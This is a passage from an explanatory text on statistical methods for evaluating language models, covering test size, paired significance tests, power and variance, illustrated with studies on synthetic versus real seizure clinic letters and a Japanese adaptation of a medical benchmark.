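### Do new tests need 1,000 questions?

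Miller concludes from the first example that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. That number depends on the three-point target and on the assumption that the models have no run-to-run variance. The formula gives these approximate numbers of cases for other targets:

| True difference | Miller's example, no run-to-run variance | Miller's example, one answer per case | Wang's rule at a score of 80%, one answer per case |
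|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 969 | 3,876 | 1,395 |
| 5 points | 349 | 1,395 | 502 |
| 10 points | 87 | 349 | 126 |
| 20 points | 22 | 87 | 31 |

A three-point target makes sense for a public leaderboard where the best models are a few points apart. A developer who would change plans only if the new model did ten points worse on lawyers' clauses needs about a tenth as many cases. Many specialist tests can be much smaller than 1,000 cases if the target is based on the decision at stake.

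But 1,000 cases may be too few to detect a three-point difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models scored between 24% and 29%. For the highest and lowest scorers, the paired standard error was 1.28 points, so the minimum detectable difference was about 3.6 points. Detecting a three-point difference would have taken about 2,100 questions, or well over 3,000 without pairing, which cut the variance by more than a third.

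### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

If every answer is simply right or wrong and each model answers once, a paired comparison comes down to counting. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between their scores. McNemar's test therefore uses only the cases on which the models disagree. If *b* is the number of cases that only A gets right and *c* is the number that only B gets right, the test statistic is

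$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96.

Suppose A judges 80 of 100 clauses correctly and B judges 70 correctly. If they disagree on 20 clauses, A must be right on 15 of those and B on 5. The statistic is 10²/20, or 5, so the difference is significant. If they disagree on 40, the split is 25 to 15, the statistic is 10²/40, or 2.5, and the same ten-point difference is not significant. With more disagreements, chance could more easily produce a difference of ten clauses.

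When there are few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. It gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. For a split of 15 to 5, that probability is 4.1%, so the result is still significant, but only just. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which is used to compare models, switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

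To plan a test, the developer needs the expected share of disagreements, *d*, as well as the target difference. For 80% power, a standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a ten-point difference, Miller's formula gives about 155 cases if the models disagree on 20% of them and about 108 if they disagree on 14%. With 155 cases, the developer can expect about 31 disagreements and the better model to be right in about 23 of them. With 108 cases, the developer can expect about 15 disagreements and the better model to be right in about 13. If the two models' errors were unrelated and their scores were 80% and 70%, they would disagree on 38% of cases, and the test would need nearly 300 cases.

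A disagreement rate of 20% is a reasonable first guess, and Wang's rule gives almost exactly that rate for two models that average 75% and differ by ten points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which compares a model's decisions on pairs of inputs to find hidden biases, also assumes 20% in its power calculation.

Past results can improve the guess. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 144 models on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. The rate at which two models agreed on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their rate of agreement on the test questions. Card and colleagues warn that this works only if both sets come from the same source. Two models trained on similar synthetic data may agree on nearly every held-out synthetic input and still disagree about many of the lawyers' clauses.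 A developer who took the disagreement rate from synthetic-style inputs would then commission too few cases.

A pilot with expert-written cases avoids that mistake but gives only a rough estimate. If the true disagreement rate is 20%, a pilot of 30 cases would contain six disagreements on average, but it could easily contain four or eight. The developer would then estimate that the full test needs about 100 cases if there were four disagreements, or about 210 if there were eight, and should plan for a number towards the upper end of that range.

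### Small tests exaggerate the differences they find

Card and colleagues applied these calculations to published research on language processing. For the MRPC paraphrase test, which has 1,725 cases, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for the test to have 80% power. Researchers had claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points on it. The sentiment test SST-2 was also underpowered, as was WNLI, a pronoun-resolution test with only 147 cases. Across the benchmarks they studied, they estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from adequately powered comparisons.

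Tests that rely on human ratings were also small. Of 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. Card and colleagues calculated that a typical study with three raters and 100 items would have too little power unless the models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. This matters for specialist cases because a lawyer or doctor often has to grade the answers as well as write the questions.

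A small test can miss a real difference, and when it does find one, it tends to exaggerate its size. Card and colleagues give the example of a new model that is truly two points better than an old one and agrees with it on 90% of cases. With 500 cases, the power is only about 25%, and when the result is significant, the observed difference is on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 cases, the power is nearly 80% and that ratio falls to 1.1.

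The exaggeration comes from the significance threshold. With 500 cases, the observed difference has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant. The true difference is only two points, so a test reaches significance only when chance pushes the observed difference upwards, and every significant result overstates the true difference.

Significant results can also exaggerate a generalisation gap when the test set is small. In the earlier example of 50 lawyers' clauses, a gap had to exceed 11.1 points to be significant. If the true gap were five points, the significant results would average about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap. A developer who saw such a result might abandon a usable model or pay for far more retraining than it needs. About one significant result in 65 would have the wrong sign, so the model would appear to do better on the lawyers' clauses than on synthetic ones.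 With 200 clauses and a true gap of ten points, the average significant result would be 10.4 points, which is close enough for most purposes.

A developer can't check for this problem afterwards by calculating the test's power from the observed gap, because an exaggerated gap makes the power look high. Card and colleagues note that such a calculation only restates the p-value. A significant result from a small test is best treated as a reason to commission more cases.

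### More than two models

A developer may want to compare several models, such as versions trained on different amounts of synthetic data, on the same expert-written cases. As with the 63 models in the GSM1k study, some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to about 4%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests once for any difference among the four models, found a false difference in about 5%. In the comparison of six real models on MMLU-Pro, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

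Corrections make real differences harder to detect. By Miller's formula, with a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, each comparison needs about 54% more cases for the same power. A developer with a small budget can avoid needing the extra cases by naming a single deciding comparison in advance. Mandujano Reyes gives no sample-size formula for the overall test and recommends simulating the planned design instead.

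Chandrahas's library runs the paired tests, corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates sample sizes. Its quick sample-size calculation assumes each model is tested on a separate set of cases, so it usually overstates how many cases a paired comparison needs. To account for some cases being harder for both models, the user has to choose the simulation option and supply a correlation.

Chandrahas also used the library to recheck a published ranking of nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight differences between neighbouring models were not significant after correction, even though the test has 14,042 questions. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers. A paired analysis might have separated some of those three pairs of models. To let others compare a new model on the same expert-written cases, a developer should therefore keep, and if possible publish,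 each model's result on every case.

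## Seizure letters at King's College London: synthetic training, 300 real test letters

If a hospital already holds thousands of suitable documents, specialists can label them instead of writing test cases. In March 2026, researchers at King's College London reported fine-tuning open language models on synthetic clinic letters to extract how often a patient with epilepsy has seizures. They tested the models on 300 real letters from King's College Hospital and on 1,166 synthetic ones. They also trained some models on real letters, so the study has all four scores needed to compare two models' generalisation gaps.

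### Ten base letters and GPT-5

GPT-5 first wrote short descriptions of how often seizures occurred. People labelled these and turned them into templates with slots for the numbers. Filling the slots produced 17,315 labelled descriptions. GPT-5 then combined each description with one of ten base letters to draft a new letter. Finally, it worked out the label again from each draft, and the researchers kept the 15,099 letters where its answer matched the intended label. The corpus cost about £300.

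That last check removes letters that GPT-5 finds hard to read. Nearly 10% of an initial batch of 1,924 failed it, mostly the more complex ones. The researchers did not filter the real letters this way, so the synthetic letters are probably easier, which tends to exaggerate the gap. (Scale AI's filter for GSM1k had the opposite effect, because it removed hard problems from the independent set.)

Doctors and nurses wrote the real letters between 2013 and 2023, before GPT-5 existed, and two senior clinicians double-checked the labels. The letters are therefore independent cases with expert labels, though they were not written as test cases. Two neurologists could easily tell real letters from synthetic ones when each judged the same 60 letters without knowing which were real. Both recognised all 30 real letters. One mistook one of the 30 synthetic letters for a doctor's work, and the other mistook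 seven. They found the synthetic letters too comprehensive and too neatly structured, and the style reminded them of American insurance paperwork.

### What 300 letters can show

The best results came from two models trained on 15,000 synthetic letters. Qwen2.5-14B, a general model, scored a micro-F1 of 0.788 on ten fine-grained categories. MedGemma-4B, a smaller medical model, scored 0.858 on four broad ones: frequent seizures, infrequent seizures, no seizures and unknown. When every letter has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals the share of letters classified correctly, so the standard-error formula for a proportion applies.

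With 300 letters and a score near 85%, the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points. If the score on the 1,166 synthetic letters is also near 85%, the minimum detectable gap is about 6.5 points, using the formula for two separate sets. Unlimited synthetic letters would lower it only to 5.8 points.

The study gives no synthetic score for its two best models, so their gaps are unknown. Their training used 15,000 of the 15,099 synthetic letters, leaving at most 99 for a test. Gaps are available for seven models that the researchers trained on only 1,548 synthetic letters. On the four broad categories, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.8% on synthetic letters and 81.6% on real ones, a gap of 3.2 points. MedGemma-4B scored 77.0% and 81.9%, so it did 4.9 points better on real letters. The seven gaps range from −5.1 to 4.2 points, and five are negative. Only the largest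 exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and only slightly, which is weak evidence when seven models were tested.

Training on synthetic letters frees real letters for testing. The researchers ran their two best models on the real training set, which those models had never seen. MedGemma-4B scored 81.9% there, against 85.8% on the 300 test letters, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 83.5% against 84.7%, so the models' ranking reversed. MedGemma's drop of 3.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it, and so could less carefully checked labels. Testing on all 1,481 of these letters, with the same 1,166 synthetic letters, would reduce the minimum detectable gap from 6.5 points to about 3.9. A developer who trains only on synthetic data should consider using all their labelled real documents for testing.

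### Categories with two to five letters

The overall score says little about rare categories. The study lists the results of one Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each fine-grained category:

| Seizure frequency in the letter | Real letters | Llama correct | Synthetic letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one per 6 months | 5 | 1 | 32 |
| One per 6 months | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Between one per 6 months and one per month | 19 | 10 | 103 |
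| One per month | 6 | 2 | 52 |
| Between one per month and one per week | 19 | 11 | 184 |
| One per week | 4 | 0 | 27 |
| Between one per week and one per day | 26 | 17 | 287 |
| One per day or more | 23 | 19 | 12 |
| Unknown | 163 | 141 | 316 |
| No seizures | 33 | 26 | 144 |
| Total | 300 | 227 | 1,166 |

Llama classified one of the five letters in the first row correctly, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for its accuracy on such letters. Llama misclassified all four letters that reported one seizure per week, yet its true accuracy on them could be as high as 60%. Even with 19 letters, the minimum detectable gap is about 32 points.

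Llama's overall score was 75.7%, but most of its correct answers were "unknown" or "no seizures". Of the 104 letters that stated a usable frequency, it classified only 60 correctly (57.7%, ±about 9.5 points). With 104 letters, the minimum detectable gap is 13.6 points, even if the synthetic score has no sampling error. A researcher who wants seizure frequencies from clinic letters cares most about these letters, so for that purpose the 300-letter test is about as precise as one with 104 cases.

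Random sampling is an expensive way to add rare cases. Five of the 300 letters (1.7%) are in the first row, so clinicians would have to label about 3,000 letters to collect 50 of that kind. The hospital's records could supply that many, since the group's earlier work drew on 51,760 epilepsy documents. It would be cheaper to have a different model sort the unlabelled letters into likely categories, then give clinicians more letters from the rare categories. The tester should still include some letters from every predicted category, at a known rate, because otherwise the test would omit any rare letters that the sorting model misclassified.

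### How the label mix creates or hides a gap

The correct answer was "unknown" for 163 of the 300 real letters (54%) but only 27% of the synthetic ones. If a model classifies "unknown" letters more accurately than the others, their larger share will by itself raise the model's score on real letters and make its generalisation gap look smaller.

The researchers also tested the same models on a more balanced subset of 150 real letters, only 25 of them "unknown". They made the subset mostly by removing "unknown" letters, so it can't measure the rare categories any better, but it shows how much the mix of categories affects the scores. Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 1,548 synthetic letters, scored 81.6% on the full set and 76.0% on the subset, which widened its gap from 3.2 points to 8.8. MedGemma-4B's score fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, and its gap went from −4.9 points to 3.8.

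Reweighting removes this effect by calculating both scores as if the two sets had the same mix. If *w*ₖ is the share of category *k* in the chosen mix and *a*ₖ is the model's accuracy on that category, the reweighted score is

$$\sum_k w_k a_k$$

Weighting Llama's accuracy on each category of real letters (*a*ₖ) by that category's share of the synthetic set (*w*ₖ) lowers its score over all ten categories from 75.7% to 65.9%. "Unknown" letters, on which it was 86.5% accurate, fall from 54% of the total to 27%. Letters reporting between one seizure per week and one per day, on which it was 65.4% accurate, rise from 9% to 25%. If Llama were equally accurate on each category in both sets, it would therefore appear to do almost ten points better on real letters, which could completely hide a true gap of ten points.

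Something like this may have happened in the study. On the fine-grained categories, the seven models seemed to do slightly better on real letters, averaging 75.1% compared with 73.5% on synthetic ones. If the other models' accuracy varied between categories as Llama's did, reweighting would turn that into a gap of about eight points. This estimate is rough because it applies Llama's results to all seven models, and some of those results come from only a handful of letters. The effect of reweighting also depends on the categories. With the four broad ones, it lowers Llama's score only from 84.7% to 84.2%, because Llama was slightly better at recognising frequent seizures than at recognising "unknown".

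Reweighting the real letters also makes the result less precise, because it gives more weight to categories with few letters. Llama's standard error rises from 2.5 points to about 3.4, as if the test had lost almost half its letters. Reweighting the synthetic score to the real mix is better, because synthetic letters are cheap enough to generate hundreds in every category. The real mix is also more relevant to how the model would be used, since the 300 letters closely match the hospital's wider collection. The published results don't include accuracy by category on the synthetic letters, so an outsider can't make this adjustment. Even if they could, reweighting by category wouldn't correct for differences within a category, such as real letters that give two conflicting frequencies.

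### Four training runs on the same 300 letters

The study reports MedGemma-4B's best score as 0.858 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The researchers trained each model four times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data and other random elements of training. The standard deviation measures how much the scores of the four resulting models differed on the same 300 letters, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which letters were in the test set. If those letters happened to be easy, all four models would have scored higher, and the standard deviation would be just as small.

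This *training-run variance* also differs from the run-to-run variance in Miller's formula, which arises when one model answers the same case more than once. The King's researchers set the temperature to zero to suppress the run-to-run variance.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), which also reports results over several seeds, warns that such figures are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports both the spread over three training runs and the uncertainty from the choice of test items, which it estimates by repeatedly resampling its 1,000 items.

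For MedGemma-4B, the choice of letters contributes a standard error of about 2.0 points. Variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so averaging four runs leaves a standard error of 1.0/√4, or 0.5 points. The two sources are independent, so their variances add, and the combined standard error is √(2.0² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 points. Nearly all of this comes from the letters, so a fifth training run would barely reduce it.

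Four runs are also too few to estimate well how much results vary between training runs. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* notes that with three runs, the true standard deviation could be from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. The same calculation for four runs gives 0.57 to 3.7 times, so MedGemma's true standard deviation could be as high as 3.7 points, against the 1.0 observed.

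Variation between training runs matters more in some other studies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a model with only the seed changed produced variation roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error on the 1,000-item test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a variance of 12.8, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, over five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. Large models are often too expensive to retrain, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score varies among the last few saved versions from a single run.

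A hospital that plans to install a particular trained model needs only the uncertainty from the test letters. A researcher who claims that synthetic training works as well as real training also needs the uncertainty from training, because someone else who follows the same training procedure will get a different model.

### The difference in gaps

Even after reweighting, the real letters may be harder or easier than the synthetic ones for any model. A second model can help to separate that from a failure to generalise. On the four broad categories, Qwen2.5-14B gave these results after training on each kind of letter:

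| Training data | Score on synthetic letters | Score on real letters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,548 synthetic letters | 84.8% | 81.6% | 3.2 points |
| 1,481 real letters | 66.6% | 81.1% | −14.5 points |
| Difference | 18.2 points | 0.5 points | 17.7 points |

The *difference in gaps* is 3.2 − (−14.5), or 17.7 points. Subtracting down the columns first gives the same answer, 18.2 − 0.5. If *A* is the model trained on synthetic letters, *B* is the model trained on real ones, and the subscripts *s* and *e* mark the synthetic and real test sets, then

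$$(A_s - A_e) - (B_s - B_e) = (A_s - B_s) - (A_e - B_e)$$

As with GSM1k, any extra difficulty that costs both models the same number of points cancels out.

The right-hand side shows how to calculate the uncertainty. Each bracket is a paired comparison of two models on the same letters, and the two sets of letters are unrelated, so the variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\text{difference in gaps}) = \frac{v_s}{N_s} + \frac{v_e}{n_e}$$

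Here *v*ₛ and *v*ₑ are the variances of the paired difference on a single synthetic and a single real letter, respectively, and *N*ₛ and *n*ₑ are the numbers of synthetic and real letters. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, *v* is the share of letters that only one model gets right, minus the square of the difference between the two models' scores.

The study doesn't publish results for each letter, so *v* must be assumed. If the two models' errors were unrelated, *v*ₛ would be about 0.35 and *v*ₑ about 0.30, giving a standard error of 3.6 points. Under Wang's rule of thumb for similar models, the values are about 0.18 and 0.15, giving a standard error of 2.6 points. The observed 17.7 points is at least 4.9 standard errors under either assumption. The minimum detectable difference in gaps is about 7 to 10 points, so this design could easily miss a difference of five points. Detecting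 a difference that small would take about 480 real letters under Wang's rule, even with unlimited synthetic ones.

The model trained on synthetic letters did as well on real letters as the model trained on real ones, so the 17.7-point difference in gaps doesn't show that it failed to generalise. Nearly all of the difference comes from the poor score on synthetic letters of the model trained on real letters. All seven models showed this weakness when the researchers trained them on real letters to name the broad category directly, each scoring between 13.7 and 17.5 points lower on synthetic letters than on real ones. The difference in gaps combines each model's loss on the kind of letter it wasn't trained on, so it doesn't show how much comes from either model.

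The models trained on real letters may also have had an unfair advantage on the real test, because their training set may have included some of the test letters. In the group's earlier study, the pool of 1,480 labelled letters included 300 double-checked ones. In the new study, the group trained on 1,481 real letters and reported that the 300 test letters were held out. The models' scores show little sign of an overlap, and it would not affect the models trained only on synthetic letters.

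### Choosing the reference model

A reference model trained on neither kind of letter would give a clearer result, because its gap would mainly reflect the difference in difficulty between them. Research on leaked test questions uses the same idea. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) measures how a model's score changes between the original and altered versions of a test, then compares that change with the change for a clean model that had not seen the questions. Some contaminated models improved slightly on the altered version, which was suspicious only because the clean model improved much more. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) uses a closer match, comparing the same model trained with and without the leaked questions to measure how much more the leak raises the score on GSM8K than on GSMPlus, a modified version.

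Suitable reference models can be hard to find. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), 9 of 11 benchmarks had no clean model among the 12 available. Adding more models yielded only a few clean ones, which were old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged the results. For the seizure letters, GPT-5 would be a poor choice because the researchers kept only the synthetic letters that it labelled correctly, so its score on them would be close to 100%.

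### When shared difficulty does not cancel

Subtracting one gap from another removes a difference in difficulty between the test sets only if that difference lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. A difference in label mix often lowers them by different amounts. On the balanced subset of 150 real letters, Qwen2.5-14B scored 5.6 points lower than on all 300 when trained on synthetic letters, and 10.3 points lower when trained on real ones, perhaps because training on real letters had made it more likely to answer "unknown". Using that subset as the real test reduces the difference in gaps from 17.7 points to 13.0 for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 22.5 to 14.8 for MedGemma-4B. Both test sets therefore need the same label mix before the gaps are subtracted.

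The two models should also differ only in their training data. In the King's study, the models trained on synthetic letters wrote out their reasoning and a structured label, while the comparison models gave a single number of seizures per month, because the real letters had no structured labels to learn from. Models can be trained on either kind of letter to give the single number, and the researchers did train some on synthetic letters this way, but they report those models' scores only on real letters. When they trained MedGemma-4B on the same real letters to name one of the four categories instead of giving a number, its score on synthetic letters rose from 54.3% to 66.2%. This reduced the difference in gaps from 22.5 points to 11.9, so almost half of the original difference came from the form of the answer.

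The subtraction also fails when one model scores near 100%, because harder cases then lower its score only slightly. This may have happened with the strongest models on GSM1k. If real letters halve every model's odds of a correct answer, a score of 80% falls to 67% and a score of 99% falls only to 98%, so the gaps differ by about 12 points. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) similarly found that the most accurate models had the smallest gaps between the English and Spanish versions of an exam.

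A high test score can even hide a failure to generalise if the model saw the test questions in training. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, mDeBERTa, scored 100% on English development questions, which it had probably seen in training, and 89.0% on the test questions. Another, XLM-R-large, scored 99.8% and 100%, so it had no gap. The researchers suspect that it had seen both sets, because it scored only 52.3% in languages without such contamination. Comparing the gaps would have made XLM-R-large look like the model that generalised better.

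Comparing odds instead of percentage points helps when both scores are moderately high. Testing Qwen2.5-14B on synthetic letters instead of real ones multiplies its odds of a correct answer by about 1.3 after synthetic training and by 0.46 after real training, so the difference between the two training methods remains when measured in odds. Near 100%, the odds depend on a few mistakes. A model with three errors in 300 has odds of 99 to 1, and three more errors would roughly halve them. When scores are that high, the tester needs harder letters or a reference model whose scores leave room for a gap.

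## JHealthBench-L: the same 79 cases in two versions

The synthetic and real seizure letters described different patients, so part of any gap between them could come from which patients were in each set. *Matched cases* remove most of that chance variation. Each case exists in two versions, for example one from a generator and one from an expert, and the tester subtracts one score from the other case by case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare two Japanese versions of a medical benchmark. The study compared two ways of scoring models, not synthetic and expert training data, so it doesn't measure a generalisation gap, but a tester can use the same design to measure one.

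### Translated and adapted consultations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains health consultations, each with a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that case. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer includes, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The case score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible points.

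For the first version, Hisada and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to translate 79 consultations with patients and other lay users into Japanese, along with their 1,030 criteria. For the second, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to suit Japanese healthcare. A specialist physician accepted, rewrote or deleted each proposal, and two other physicians reviewed the result, which has 1,022 criteria.

A consultation about severe chest pain shows why the cases were worth adapting. It was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated criteria award nine points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers. None of the 18 models' 54 answers earned those points. The adapted criterion requires 119, the Japanese emergency number, and 48 of the 54 answers met it.

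The average scores barely reflect such changes. Across the 18 models, the mean rose by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 4.9 points. The models' ranking also stayed much the same. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.817, so 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. Some of those reversals were large. For example, Weblab-MedLLM, a Japanese medical model, led GPT-6.1-Sol by 2.0 points on the translated version and trailed it by 6.4 on the adapted one.

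Hisada and colleagues give an interval for the shift in each of six additional models, which implies standard errors of 1.6 to 2.5 points. By the 2.8 rule, the smallest shift that 79 matched cases could detect in one model is therefore about 4.5 to 7.1 points. With 79 unmatched cases, each marked right or wrong, and a score of 80%, the minimum detectable gap would be 12.6 points. Matching accounts for only part of that improvement. Each case score also combines about 13 criteria and three answers, so it varies less than a single right-or-wrong result, although 13 criteria within one case give much less information than 13 separate cases.

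Averaging over 18 models added less precision than it would have if their sampling errors were independent. The standard error of the mean shift is about 1.1 points instead of about 0.4, which implies a correlation of roughly a third between the errors of any two models. The errors are probably more strongly correlated among models from one family, such as the ten Mistral models on GSM1k.

### Verdicts that change when nothing else does

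In 44 of the 79 cases, the conversation is identical in both versions, so Hisada and colleagues could grade the same answers under both sets of criteria. Where the text of a criterion had changed, the verdict changed 17.7% of the time. But the verdict also changed 7.3% of the time on 183 criteria that were identical in both versions, even though the same grader was judging the same answer by the same criterion. The 17.7% should therefore not all be attributed to the new wording.

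Subtracting the random flips leaves about ten percentage points of verdict changes due to the new text. The true figure could be closer to 12, because a random flip sometimes cancels a real change. It could also be lower, if the modified criteria are harder to judge and so produce more random flips. Not all of these changes come from adaptation to Japan. Verdicts changed 10.7% of the time for criteria that GPT-5.5 had only retranslated, compared with 25.5% for those adapted to Japanese practice.

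If a tester asks a model the same question several times and grades each answer once, the scores mix variation in the answers with grading noise. The tester can separate the two only by regrading saved answers. Doing so helps decide whether to collect more answers to each question or to reduce grading noise by grading each answer several times or using a more consistent grader.

A grader's noise still needs to be measured when its temperature is set to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four graders repeat the same judgements ten times at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader. Close decisions are the least stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of good answers at the normal temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's own majority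 verdict. A majority vote needed an average of 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the result of 50 repeats.

Grading noise matters less when each case has more verdicts. If two gradings disagree 7.3% of the time, grading alone gives a single verdict a variance of half that, or about 0.037. For a test with one right-or-wrong verdict per case and a score of 80%, that is nearly a quarter of the total variance of 0.16. In JHealthBench-L, the noise is spread over about 13 criteria and three answers per case. If all the criteria counted equally, grading noise alone would give one model's shift a standard error of about half a point. Ayyagari likewise found that the noise mostly averaged out of total scores. About 5% of the main grader's verdicts flipped, yet the same models came top in all ten runs. The noisier graders, however, reshuffled their top three or top five in about half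 of the comparisons between runs.

Regrading can't reveal that a grader is consistently too harsh. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations with 997 verdicts settled by physicians. All nine gave lower case scores than the physicians, by 4.6 points for the grader that Hisada and colleagues chose and by 21.9 points for GPT-6.1-Sol. The gap is unaffected if a grader takes the same number of points off synthetic and expert cases, but if it is harsher on expert cases, perhaps because their answers take less familiar forms, it creates a gap that doesn't come from the model under test.

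To rule that out, specialists have to grade a sample of answers from both test sets. Hisada and colleagues collected physicians' verdicts only for the adapted version, so on the translated version they could directly check the grader only on the 240 criteria whose text was unchanged. Each answer also needs more than one specialist, because two physicians who graded the same answers agreed on only 75.6% of verdicts before discussion.

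### When matching beats a large synthetic set

Suppose *n* cases each have a synthetic version and an expert version. Let *σ*² be the variance of a model's score from case to case, assumed equal in the two versions, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores on the two versions of a case. The variance of the measured gap is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}$$

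This is the formula for a paired comparison of two models, applied to one model and two versions of each case. Matching the versions changes the uncertainty of the gap but not its size, because the difference between two averages is the same however the records are paired (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*).

Using thousands of unrelated synthetic-style inputs instead gives a variance of about *σ*²/*n*. Matching gives a smaller variance only if 2(1 − *r*) < 1, which means *r* > 0.5. Below that, the tester would do better to ignore the matching, because a score on *n* synthetic versions has as much sampling error as a score on *n* expert versions, and a weak correlation doesn't cancel enough of it.

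For a model that scores about 80%, so that *σ*² is 0.16, the 2.8 rule gives these results:

| Design | Minimum detectable gap with 100 expert cases | Expert cases needed to detect ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of unmatched synthetic inputs | 11.2 points | 126 |
| Matched cases, *r* = 0.3 | 13.3 points | 176 |
| Matched cases, *r* = 0.7 | 8.7 points | 76 |

At *r* = 0.3 the variance is 1.4*σ*²/*n*, so matching needs 50 more expert cases. At *r* = 0.7 it is 0.6*σ*²/*n*, and matching saves 50. If the two versions differ in variance, the threshold changes, and matching saves expert cases when *r* exceeds *σ*ₛ/(2*σ*ₑ), where *σ*ₛ and *σ*ₑ are the standard deviations on the synthetic and expert versions. With scores of 90% on the synthetic version and 80% on the expert version, the threshold is 0.375.

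Even that may be hard to reach if the model answers each version only once. On the curve that Wang fitted, half the variance in a model's score came from variation between its answers to the same question, so two identical copies of a case, answered once each, would have a correlation of only 0.5. Averaging *K* answers to each copy raises the correlation to *K*/(*K* + 1), which is 0.75 with three answers and 0.91 with ten. Two versions in different words will correlate less than two identical copies, and grading noise lowers the correlation further. A tester who pays for matched cases should therefore plan on several answers to each version.

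A pilot won't settle whether *r* is high enough. If 30 matched cases gave an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. Fortunately the tester doesn't have to choose between the two designs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied a method that combines a few expensive human ratings of machine translations with many cheap automatic ones. The same algebra applies to a few matched cases and a large synthetic set:

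$$\text{gap} = \bar{s}_N - \left[\bar{e}_n - \lambda(\bar{s}_n - \bar{s}_N)\right]$$

Here *s̄*_N is the average score on the large synthetic set, and *s̄*ₙ and *ē*ₙ are the averages on the synthetic and expert versions of the matched cases. If the model scores three points higher on the synthetic versions of the matched cases than on the large set, those cases were probably a little easy, so the formula lowers the expert average by 3*λ* points. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the matching, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary matched comparison. With equal variances and a very large synthetic set, the best value of *λ* is *r*, and the variance of the estimate falls to *σ*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*.

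Used this way, matching helps at least slightly whenever there is any correlation. Detecting a ten-point gap would take 115 expert cases at *r* = 0.3 and 64 at *r* = 0.7, compared with 126 for the unmatched design. The method requires the synthetic halves of the matched cases to come from the same population as the large set. The tester must also estimate *λ* from the data, which is imprecise with a few dozen cases. For small samples, Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation but assumes the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

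### What matching does to independence

The easiest way to produce a highly correlated pair is to have an expert edit a generated case. But the edited case isn't independent of the generated one, because it may keep the generator's phrasing, structure and choice of subject. If a lawyer corrects the legal errors in a generated clause but leaves the phrase "in its sole discretion", a classifier that detects only that phrase will do well on both versions, and the test will give a precise estimate of zero for the gap.

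In JHealthBench-L, the specialists adopted GPT-5.5's proposal for 80.7% of criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. After all the reviews, 82.4% of the model's substantive proposals were still unchanged. This is a good result for adaptation, since physicians had checked every item and the two reviewers passed 93.6% of criteria without comment. It would be a serious problem in a test of synthetic training, because the generator would have written most of the "expert" text.

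Some traces of the drafting remain in the finished benchmark. Criteria that GPT-5.5 had edited or adapted were typically 15% longer in the final text than in translation. The physicians' own rewrites were 13% longer, either because Japanese practice takes more words to describe or because the physicians had the drafts in front of them. Hisada and colleagues observe that the model tended to add detail, while the physicians deleted and restructured. This difference is partly a result of their prompt, which told the model not to delete, merge or split criteria.

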